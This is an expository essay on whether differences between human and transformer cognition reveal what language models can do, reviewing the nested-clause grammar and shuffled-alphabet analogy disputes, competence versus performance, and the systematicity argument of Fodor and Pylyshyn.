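# Whether the difference between human and transformer cognition is a guide to what language models can and cannot do

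## The question and the four inferences behind it

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text, one small piece at a time, after training on a very large amount of human writing. Nearly all of them use the same design, the transformer, which learns and processes information quite differently from a person. People often infer from that difference what the programs can do. They say that a system that predicts text cannot reason, or that a system that makes mistakes no person would make cannot understand.

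Results from 2026 make such verdicts hard to reach. In early August OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) counted one of them, the first construction of a non-sofic group, among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. In November researchers at Google DeepMind published a test that includes a picture of coffee mugs. The task is to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several models from different companies got it wrong.

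The mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 easy questions grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a family only if a model got it right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the average of those five fell to 85.8 percent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 92.4 percent, which means it still made a mistake in about one family out of thirteen. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged intelligence".

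A model that gets the mug question wrong may be unable to count, or it may count well but see badly. Only the first explanation bears on group theory, because it would mean that the model's mathematics is something other than reasoning. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. The models' success at hard mathematics needs to be interpreted with the same care. Gowers doubts that they are better than all people at all mathematics, because if they were, their speed would already have produced a great many results.

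### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer works on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Tokens can stand for anything. Bhatia (2026), *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the sliding-tile puzzle, in which a player puts fifteen tiles in order. Bhatia invents a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols of a sentence give the starting board, and each symbol after that names the tile to slide next. When a model trained on such sentences predicts the next token, it is choosing a move. The phrase "next-token predictor" thus describes a model's output without specifying what must happen inside the model for that output to be right.

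The vectors pass through a stack of layers, like the floors of a tall building in the comparison that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Each layer transforms them and hands the results up to the next. The characteristic step is self-attention, which Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, describes as follows. For every token the model computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the other tokens and gets a score for each, then scales the scores into weights. If the weights for token *i* are *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, adding up to 1, and the value vectors are *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, the attention step yields for token *i* the mixture *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + …

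Mitchell uses the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". If the weights at the token "he" are 0.7 for "student", 0.2 for "professor" and 0.1 in total for the other tokens, the mixture at "he" consists mostly of information from "student". The top layer can then give a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" and almost none to "grapes". A real model runs many of these comparisons in parallel in every layer, and different comparisons pick up different relations between words.

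Recurrent networks, an older design, read one word at a time and had to compress everything they had read into a single memory state. A transformer takes in all its tokens together. Millière notes that this makes it good at relating words that are far apart, but that it can also make it struggle with tasks that need strict step-by-step processing, such as counting. He also warns that the word "attention" is misleading, because the design came from work on machine translation, not from research on human attention or other cognitive science.

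At the start of training, the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that the correct word gets a higher probability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of these connection strengths. Later rounds of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. In one kind, as Mitchell describes it, human workers pick the best of several replies, and their choices become training data.

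A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of the input through all its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can use earlier partial results. In theory, each added token enlarges the range of problems the model can solve. Dutta and colleagues looked inside models to see whether they use the written steps, and found several circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation, that draw information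 from those steps.

Reasoning models are language models with extra training to exploit this. Developers usually train them first on selected examples of worked reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check, as in mathematics. Whoever runs such a model can set how much it writes before answering, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting it write more raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. A proof about a single forward pass therefore covers only one component of the systems that now solve hard problems. That component has also improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that newer models have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

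### What people bring to a problem

A person working on a problem can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once. This limit on working memory is why people do long multiplication on paper. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who fails a problem as mental arithmetic but solves it immediately with pen and paper with a model that fails when it must answer directly but succeeds with a chain of thought. The parallel is good, although the student is limited by working memory and the model by the number of steps it can take. The student can take as many steps as patience allows, and a transformer has access to its whole input at every pass.

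People also learn language from far less data. Millière puts human exposure at millions of words, where standard models train on billions, and describes experiments that train small models on human-sized collections, including transcripts of parents talking to children. People also keep learning, and a Microsoft podcast comparing transformers with the brain calls the brain's architecture "continuously learning". A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed once training ends, so a fact that a user mentions in conversation is available only while it stays in the input or in notes that other software feeds back in. This difference is becoming less sharp, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at the time of use.

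Mitchell thinks the most important difference may be that a language model has no body and no desires of its own, whereas people seek out information, intervene in the world and care about what happens as a result. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued from this difference in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world that the words describe, and that training therefore produces one.

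Mitchell partly agrees with Sutskever, since much about the physical and social world does get into text. The remaining dispute is whether a task requires what text leaves out, which has to be asked separately for each task. The premise is also dated. Many current models take in images as well as text, and many act through software tools and receive the results, so "language alone" no longer describes them, though "no body" mostly still does.

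### Three levels of description

Two systems can be alike in one respect and different in another, and much confusion in this debate comes from not saying which respect is meant. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a remedy in *Vision* (1982), which describes information-processing systems at three levels. The first is the problem the system solves, defined by which output belongs to which input. The second is the procedure it uses to get from input to output. The third is the physical realisation of that procedure, in nerve cells, silicon or something else.

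Suppose two people are looking up words in a thousand-page dictionary. Anna starts at page one and turns the pages until she finds the word. Ben opens the book in the middle, sees which half the word must be in, and repeats the process with that half. Both always find the right page, so they are the same at the level of the problem, but their procedures differ so much that Anna may need to check a thousand pages and Ben never more than about ten. A computer program could follow Ben's procedure exactly and differ from him only in its physical realisation.

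Suppose the binder put page 700 between pages 99 and 100. Anna still finds every word. But when Ben looks for a word on the misplaced page, he opens the book in the middle and concludes that the word comes later. He then rules out the first half, where the page now is, and never finds the word. So two different procedures can give the same results in all ordinary cases but different results in one special kind of case, which anyone who knows the procedures could predict.

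Distinguishing these levels helps answer the complaint that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that the complaint confuses them. At the level where a model predicts tokens, a human brain predicts the next bit of sensory input, and at the levels where the brain does something richer, the model may too. Neuroscientists dispute how far the brain is a prediction machine, but the objection doesn't depend on that. It requires only that a training target differs from the procedure that training produces. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet humans can also do algebra.

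Millière and Rathkopf point out that if we define an ability partly by how the brain physically realises it, then no silicon system can have it, and no experiment is needed to establish that. For the question to stay open to evidence, we have to ask it at the level of procedure.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf redefine them so that they don't presuppose anything specifically human. In their definitions, performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

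A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who panics can perform badly despite having it. Both can happen with language models. Mitchell recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems in training. For the opposite case, Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that refines an internal state in repeated rounds before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds the same network favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

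Researchers routinely apply the distinction to people in both directions. For language models, according to Millière and Rathkopf, they apply it almost only to explain away good scores. An example from Lupyan's earlier experiments, which Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) cite in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, shows the imbalance. People who can correctly state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often judge 798 to be odd, yet nobody concludes that they lack the concept of an even number.

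Whether a model counts as competent depends heavily on what "ideal conditions" include. If they can include more rounds of computation, perhaps they can also include a calculator, or a person who points out the model's mistakes. With generous enough conditions, one can find competence almost anywhere. To guard against this, Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only when the obstacle that caused it has nothing to do with the ability under test. They call such obstacles auxiliary factors. The rule is sensible, but it requires some prior agreement on what the ability consists of, and the two sides often disagree about that.

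### The four inferences

Arguments from the difference between people and transformers to what transformers can do nearly always take one of four forms.

1. *From failure to lack of ability.* A model fails at something people do easily, so it lacks the ability that the task calls for.
2. *From an unlike mechanism to a narrow ability.* A model succeeds, but by internal steps unlike a person's, so its success will not carry over to new cases.
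3. *From errors to mechanisms.* A model makes the mistakes people make, so it works as people do. Or it makes different mistakes, so it works differently.
4. *From a known difference to the place of the failures.* Models differ from people in some known respect, in their training, their input or their architecture, so they will fail on those tasks where that respect matters.

The inference from failure to lack of ability, as in the coffee mug example, is unreliable because a wrong answer can have many other causes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper against treating intelligence as a single scale, argues that even the most capable systems should be expected to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. Likewise, according to the paper, success on an IQ test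 does not justify assuming that a machine has broad abilities. A failure is still strong evidence that the ability is missing if it persists after experimenters have removed the other plausible causes.

The example of Ben and his dictionary bears on the inference that a system that works differently from us has narrow abilities. His method might look like a trick to someone who has only ever turned pages, but it can find any word in a properly bound dictionary, and would take only about twenty looks in a book of a million pages. It is limited by its assumption that the pages are in order. Specific facts about a method, such as what it assumes, can therefore help a lot in judging what it can do, while its unfamiliarity alone doesn't help at all.

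Errors are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they seem, because different procedures can produce the same answers over a wide range of questions. With a sound dictionary, Anna and Ben have identical records. To tell them apart, one has to know enough about the candidate procedures to find cases where they give different answers. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because a system may have an abstract grasp of a problem and express it only some of the time, or may lack that grasp and behave as though it had it. They therefore went beyond comparing answers and altered the activity of neurons inside the models. No one can do the same to the people in the comparison, so the evidence about them is always behavioural.

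A fourth inference goes in the opposite direction, from a known difference as the cause to a prediction of where a model will fail, and that prediction can turn out false. For example, transformers process their tokens in parallel, so one could guess before running any test that they may have trouble counting. This inference also has a more limited conclusion than the other three, because it concerns where a model will fail and does not imply that the model lacks understanding or that more training or a chain of thought could not fix the weakness.

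### Where the main positions stand

Mitchell thinks the differences mark limits. In her view, the inconsistency of language models arguably comes from their intrinsic nature as networks trained to mimic human language, and their bizarre errors show that any internal models of the world they have are not like ours. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and offers six principles for assessing it better.

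Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model's method is not defective just because it differs from the human one, and they call the habit of treating such differences as defects "mechanistic chauvinism". They would use human abilities as a first template when looking for a model's abilities, then revise the template based on what they find.

Tom McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), start from the fact that language models are trained to predict text, and expect the models' failures to follow from that. On this view, the difference between people and models is useful mainly for predicting which tasks models will do badly.

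Studdiford and Lupyan question what the comparison assumes about people. They gave 142 people and 46 models everyday cause-and-effect problems, found similar patterns of error, and concluded that both rely heavily on pattern matching, which critics fault the models for.

Pachocki considers machine intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and adds that a system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them. As models surpass people in more respects, Pachocki expects their capabilities to become harder to judge.

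These positions conflict less often than their slogans suggest. Mitchell agrees with Millière and Rathkopf that the mechanisms differ. They disagree about how much the difference limits generality, which experiments can address. Mitchell and Pachocki both use the word "alien". Mitchell's essay treats the strangeness as a reason to distrust high benchmark scores, because tests built for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine. Pachocki sees it as a reason for extreme caution about what comes next, because no one can assume that such a system will carry human principles into new situations as a person would.

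## Nested sentences and scrambled alphabets: was the test fair?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers twice argued over whether a language model's failure meant it lacked an ability, once in grammar and once in analogies. Both times, people had outscored the models on what looked like the same task, and critics replied that the people had done an easier version.

### Verbs inside nested clauses

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Agreement is harder to get right when one clause sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The outer subject, "keys", goes with "are", and the inner subject, "man", goes with "holds". A reader who matched each verb to the nearest noun would expect "cabinets hold", so choosing "holds" takes some grasp of the sentence's structure. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky regard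 the ability to put clauses inside clauses, with no fixed limit, as a hallmark of human language, so a failure on these sentences would matter more than an ordinary grammatical mistake.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested transformers of the time, including four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. They gave each model the sentence up to the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong forms. When the inner clause was short, as in "The keys that the man holds are", the models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. The researchers then lengthened that clause by three words, such as "near the cabinet". In the hardest condition, with a singular noun like "man" between two plural ones, the GPT-2 models did worse than chance, systematically favouring the wrong form.

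The models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is further from its subject, so distance alone could not explain the result. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that the far larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in this condition. People had done better on such sentences in an earlier experiment, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' handling of syntax was brittle compared with humans'.

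The whole dispute depends on that earlier experiment. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks, the older design that reads one word at a time. They found that a network used only a few of its 1,300 units to keep track of whether a subject was singular or plural across a long stretch of text. Switching off two units pushed accuracy below chance for plural subjects. They reasoned that such a small mechanism could hold only one subject's number at a time, so the network should keep track of the outer subject and lose the inner one, which it did. They then asked whether people have the same weakness, and 61 Italian-speaking students did make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. They also predicted that a longer inner clause would make this worse for people, but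 found no clear support for this.

The students saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". They knew in advance that some sentences would contain errors. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences covering every type in the experiment, followed by 270 more. After each one, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad…"), depending on the answer. The transformers got only the beginning of a sentence, with no instructions, practice or feedback to indicate that its grammar was being tested.

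In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen corrected this imbalance by putting several example sentences before each test sentence he gave to Chinchilla, a transformer from DeepMind. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given such examples also matched or beat people on sentences nested more deeply than any the students had read. Lampinen also reanalyzed the students' answers. Even after the practice block, the students seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. The human average thus included a good deal of learning during the task, across 540 sentences with feedback, while Chinchilla had only a few examples and no feedback.

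The examples are more likely than Chinchilla's size to have closed the gap. Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, but GPT-3 is larger still and failed without examples. A better objection is that if the examples all follow one template, a model could learn a rule such as "the first verb goes with the second noun" and get every sentence right without working out its structure. But the students could have learned the same rule from their practice and feedback, so this objection weakens the evidence for both the students and the model. The success at greater depths also counts somewhat against the objection.

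Not every mismatch favoured the people. The students could not look back at a word after it disappeared, while a transformer has its whole input available at every step. The students also read Italian, whereas the main models read English. Lampinen's reply removes the reason for thinking that transformers can't process nested clauses. But given these mismatches, it doesn't prove that they process them as people do, or even that they would do better than people under equal conditions.

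### Deeper nesting and newer models

Later tests examine comprehension instead of verb endings. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, put together 360 sentences, nested one to six levels deep, with 9,720 questions about who did what and why. One sentence with two levels of nesting is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". A model could answer some questions about it just from knowing what trucks and bicycles tend to do, so half the sentences describe unlikely events, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that relies on structure should do equally well on the plausible and the unlikely sentences.

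Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without first writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy fell from about 80 percent at one level of nesting to between 24 and 52 percent at six, and from the third level on they did worse on unlikely sentences than on likely ones. On the easiest questions at six levels, Claude answered 80.9 percent correctly for likely sentences and 43.0 percent for unlikely ones. This looks like strong evidence that the model guesses from meaning when the structure gets too complicated.

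When Claude could reason before answering, however, the two figures rose to 94.6 and 91.9 percent, which closed nearly all of the gap. The other two models also improved overall, but they gained more on the likely sentences, so written reasoning did not remove their dependence on meaning. In one case, Gemini worked through a sentence in which a teacher reads a mailman his rights, then declined to name the teacher because nobody "directly" read him his rights.

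Madhusudan and colleagues think a basic limitation remains, because even with reasoning Claude scored only about 60 percent on the hardest questions at six levels of nesting. But those questions seem to measure more than nesting. For plausible sentences with a single nested clause, such as "The dog that the mailman startled barked", Claude without reasoning got 99.2 percent of the easy questions right and 44.5 percent of the hard ones. One of the hard questions is "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", and the answer key gives "none". A model can know who startled whom and still not guess that "none" is the expected answer.

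The researchers also tried the questions on 24 volunteers, who saw one sentence each and had no practice. For likely sentences, the volunteers scored 83 percent at one level of nesting, 67 at two, 39 at three and 72 at four. Each figure comes from three people who gave 18 answers in total about one sentence, so the higher score at four levels probably means little. Claude with reasoning averaged about 86 percent at three levels, and the volunteers' scores are no evidence that unpractised people would do better. All of these models came out by mid-2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

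### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The second dispute started from puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented to study analogy. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because they notice that the last letter moved one step along the alphabet and do the same to the new string. Harder versions require the solver to stretch the rule. For instance, the natural answer for *iijjkkll* is *iijjkkmm*, because each pair of letters is now treated as a single letter.

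In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 had outscored the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles, without seeing any solved examples. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. Sceptics suggested that GPT-3 might have been drawing on familiar sequences, since the alphabet in its usual order and puzzles about it are common on the internet.

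Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet while keeping the rule the same. They printed the new order, which includes the sequences *b f z t n* and *p d i c s*, above each puzzle. If *bfzt* changes to *bfzn*, then *pdic* should change to *pdis*, because *s* now comes after *c*. A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will write *pdid*.

The logic of such variants comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), which made similar changes to other tasks, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9. A general method should stay accurate after the change, whereas a method tailored to the usual conditions should become less accurate. The models tested mostly stayed above chance but did worse than under the usual conditions, which suggests a mixture of the two methods.

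Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, carried out the most thorough version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became stranger. Lewis and Mitchell also took two other kinds of problem from the 2023 work: filling the empty cell in a three-by-three grid of digits, and picking which of two stories has the same chain of causes as a third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

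| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest, all alphabets | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings, hardest, all letter alphabets | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| Digit grids, empty cell at the end | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Digit grids, empty cell anywhere | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Grids with symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78.4 | 72.2 |

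Lampinen's complaint applies less to the letter puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell tried three ways of phrasing them for the models, including one that copied the instructions for people and added a solved example, and kept whichever worked best. They also checked that the models could read the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the preceding letter correctly 97 percent of the time even for letters that had moved.

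### The counting reply

Lewis and Mitchell published their first letter-string results early in 2024. Within months, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), arguing that a shuffled alphabet turns the puzzle into a test of counting. The solver has to find that *b*, *f*, *z* and *t* are letters 6 to 9 of the new alphabet, notice that the 9th letter has been replaced by the 10th, and make the same change to letters 21 to 24. Language models of the time were notoriously bad at finding positions in a list, so they might understand the analogy and still answer wrongly because they miscounted.

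To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small computer programs. Without being told to, it used them for the alphabet, mostly to look up the positions of letters. GPT-4's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's when it had this tool, and clearly worse when it didn't. The result was nearly the same with a freshly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

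The pattern of mistakes also fits. In some puzzles the change was two steps along the alphabet, which takes more counting than one step, and both people and GPT-4 without the tool found these harder. When the task was to extend a string by a letter two steps on, GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong even with the tool. In those nine it assumed the step was one instead of using a program to measure it. In the tenth it used a program and answered correctly.

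Some of the remaining errors were arguably valid answers. Suppose *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. The two rules give different answers for the next string, *hrqaj*, and only the intended rule's answer counts as correct. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46 percent) followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

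This is a good argument, but the experiment changed more than the ability to count. The prompt for plain GPT-4 asked for only the answer, with no explanation, while the version with the tool usually wrote a long chain of thought before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from working step by step rather than from the programs, which would still be a defence of GPT-4, but on different grounds.

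Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzle with *pdic* doesn't require counting, because one needs to know only what comes after *c*, not that *p* is the 21st letter. Knowing what comes next is an instance of the general idea of a successor, which they say the puzzle is meant to test. Their comprehension check also weakens the counting reply. If GPT-4 could name the next letter every time, trouble with counting should not have stopped it from solving puzzles that need one step along the alphabet.

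Millière and Rathkopf side mostly with Webb. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can glance back at the printed alphabet, so the burden hardly slows them down. This explains less than it seems to, because GPT-4 also had the alphabet in its input and could evidently find a letter's neighbour there. Perhaps GPT-4 struggled to work out the rule, find the right place and apply the rule all at once, without writing anything down. That would explain why it succeeded at the separate steps but failed at the whole task, and why it improved with a chain of thought.

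Counting also has little to do with the other results in the table, which Lewis and Mitchell published after the reply. Moving the empty cell of a grid lowered GPT-4's accuracy by more than 33 percentage points, although in a separate check it found the empty cell nine times out of nine. Comparing two stories doesn't require counting either, but GPT-4 got 18 out of 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second, a preference that people did not show.

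Both sides tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and neither tried a reasoning model, which can number the letters in its chain of thought before answering. If the counting reply is right, or if the obstacle was the lack of written steps, the weakness with shuffled alphabets should have shrunk or disappeared in the models of 2026. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helps today's models far more with text and symbols than with perception, which suggests that it has.

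### Three ways to fail at something one can do

The defenders in both disputes blamed what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors. Psychologists know such obstacles well from testing animals and children. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but ignore a mark on its forehead because the mark doesn't bother it. A bilingual child may miss a word on a vocabulary test because the word from the other language interferes.

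For language models they distinguish three sorts. The most familiar is a task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank measured one in 2024 by comparing two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. In the first, they showed a model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply with the number of the better one. In the second, they asked the model nothing and measured the probability it assigned to each sentence.

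A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive words, each given the words before it:

P(every child has studied) = P(every) × P(child | every) × P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

The first two factors are the same for both sentences. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 after "every child" and "have" only 0.001, the grammatical sentence will almost certainly get the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the two methods gave different results, and that models often did better when judged by their probabilities. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from using it, and young children can use grammar rules before they can answer questions about them.

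Some linguists object that this comparison is unfair, because nobody can read such probabilities out of a person, and because people judge a sentence to be grammatical or not instead of ranking it against another. Millière replies that preferences between nearly identical sentences still reveal what a model is sensitive to, and that they agree with human judgements. Reading probabilities also doesn't guarantee a fair test. Lakretz and colleagues used probabilities to test models on the nested sentences, but the models still had no indication of what the task was.

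Another group consists of limits on computation at the time of answering. A chain of thought can relieve these, as it did for Claude with deeply nested sentences. The last kind is interference, in which a network contains a good method for a problem but another process inside it disrupts the result. Researchers found this in small transformers that learned a form of addition, where memorised answers kept lowering the scores after a general method had formed.

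### How good are people?

A comparison can also go wrong on the human side. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a habit he saw in animal research of defining mental abilities by the human example and then exaggerating how well humans do. Animals then fall short because they are being compared with an idealised person.

It's easy to make this mistake with nested sentences because grammarians can take them apart neatly on paper. But *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites decades of evidence that people often misunderstand sentences with two nested clauses, or judge them ungrammatical. It also discusses the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take this to mean that one should never ignore a head injury, but it literally means that one can ignore them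 all. If only language models misread it, it would be a popular example of how they fail to understand language.

The letter puzzles are similar. People got a quarter of the simplest ones wrong and nearly three quarters of the hardest. On the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better than Webb's students had. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which people serve as the standard and how much practice they have had. These results don't explain away GPT-4's drop on shuffled alphabets, since shuffling didn't lower people's scores on the simplest puzzles. But researchers need to measure how well people do a task rather than assume they can do it.

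### Can auxiliary factors excuse anything?

An obvious worry about this defence is that it never has to end. Whenever a model fails, a sympathetic researcher can think of some obstacle, remove it, and test the model again.

Millière and Rathkopf require that the supposed obstacle actually lower performance and be independent of the ability under test. They add that the failure should come from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes, and that the most direct way to find out is to look inside the model. Hu and Frank's example easily meets the first two conditions. So does the absence of instructions for the nested sentences, because knowing what an experimenter wants is not part of anyone's grammar. The students apparently did no better than chance on the hard sentences at first, so they too would lack grammatical ability if, as a defender of the original result could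 still insist, the real thing should show itself without any preparation.

Counting satisfies the first condition better than the second. The number of steps affected GPT-4's accuracy, and in the ten puzzles described above, the outcome depended on whether GPT-4 used a program to measure them. That pattern would be unlikely if counting were only an excuse. But the two sides disagree about whether counting is independent of the ability being tested. Webb sees the ability as recognizing that two changes are alike, and the alphabet as just material. For Lewis and Mitchell, the ability includes handling an idea like "successor" in an unfamiliar order, so a solver that succeeds only with a program that turns letters into numbers has avoided the problem. More experiments can't settle this until the two sides agree on what they mean by analogical reasoning.

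An excuse should also have testable limits. If poor counting is what holds a model back, it should do badly on other tasks that require counting and well on analogies that don't. The grids are a problem for this excuse because GPT-4 did badly on them even though they require no counting. A defender could suggest that the position of the empty cell matters. When the empty cell is at the end, filling it in simply continues the text, which is what training prepares a model for. When it is in the middle, the model has to use entries that come after the gap and then give its answer out of order. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by letting the model copy the grid with its rows and columns rearranged so that the gap comes last, and then asking again. If its accuracy returned to about 80 percent, the position of the gap would have been an auxiliary factor. If it stayed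 near 48 percent, this excuse would have failed, and the case that GPT-4 had learned a narrower skill than its original scores suggested would be stronger.

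## Word order and symbols: an old argument about what neural networks lack

The disputes over nested sentences and shuffled alphabets started from test results, but an older argument started from the design of neural networks. In 1988, decades before neural networks could hold a conversation, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought works by combining symbols according to their structure. In their view, a neural network either lacks such symbols or is just one way of building a machine that has them.

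They argued against connectionism, which tries to explain the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to each other along connections of different strengths. Transformers descend from those networks. The paper was about the human mind, but anyone who accepts its premises has a reason to expect certain failures from transformers.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a native speaker's command of language systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, however, may have memorised how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic too, even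 in animals. They would bet against finding a creature that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

The premise of systematicity is deliberately modest, in that it doesn't depend on anything infinite. Chomsky's followers had argued from people's ability, in principle, to understand infinitely many sentences, and connectionists replied that real people get lost after a few nested clauses.

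Fodor and Pylyshyn explain it by saying that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in different positions. They add that the mind has operations that respond only to form. For example, a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works equally well whether P is two words long or two hundred. They call a system with both features classical, and ordinary computers are the standard example.

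In a simple connectionist network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", with a connection that lets activity in the first excite the second. The first unit has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label. Training strengthens the connection, typically because the two things have often occurred together. Nothing in the design therefore prevents a network from inferring that John went to the store when the input says that he went with one other person, or with three others, but not when it says that he went with two. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that such gaps should "proliferate arbitrarily". They argued that because people don't have these gaps, the mind can't be such a network.

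Adding units for "John as subject", "Mary as object" and so on would not solve the problem. The same six units would represent both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". More specific units would remove the confusion, but the network would soon need about as many of them as there are sentences. A unit for "John as subject" would also be no more related to "John as object" than to any other unit, so systematicity would still be unexplained.

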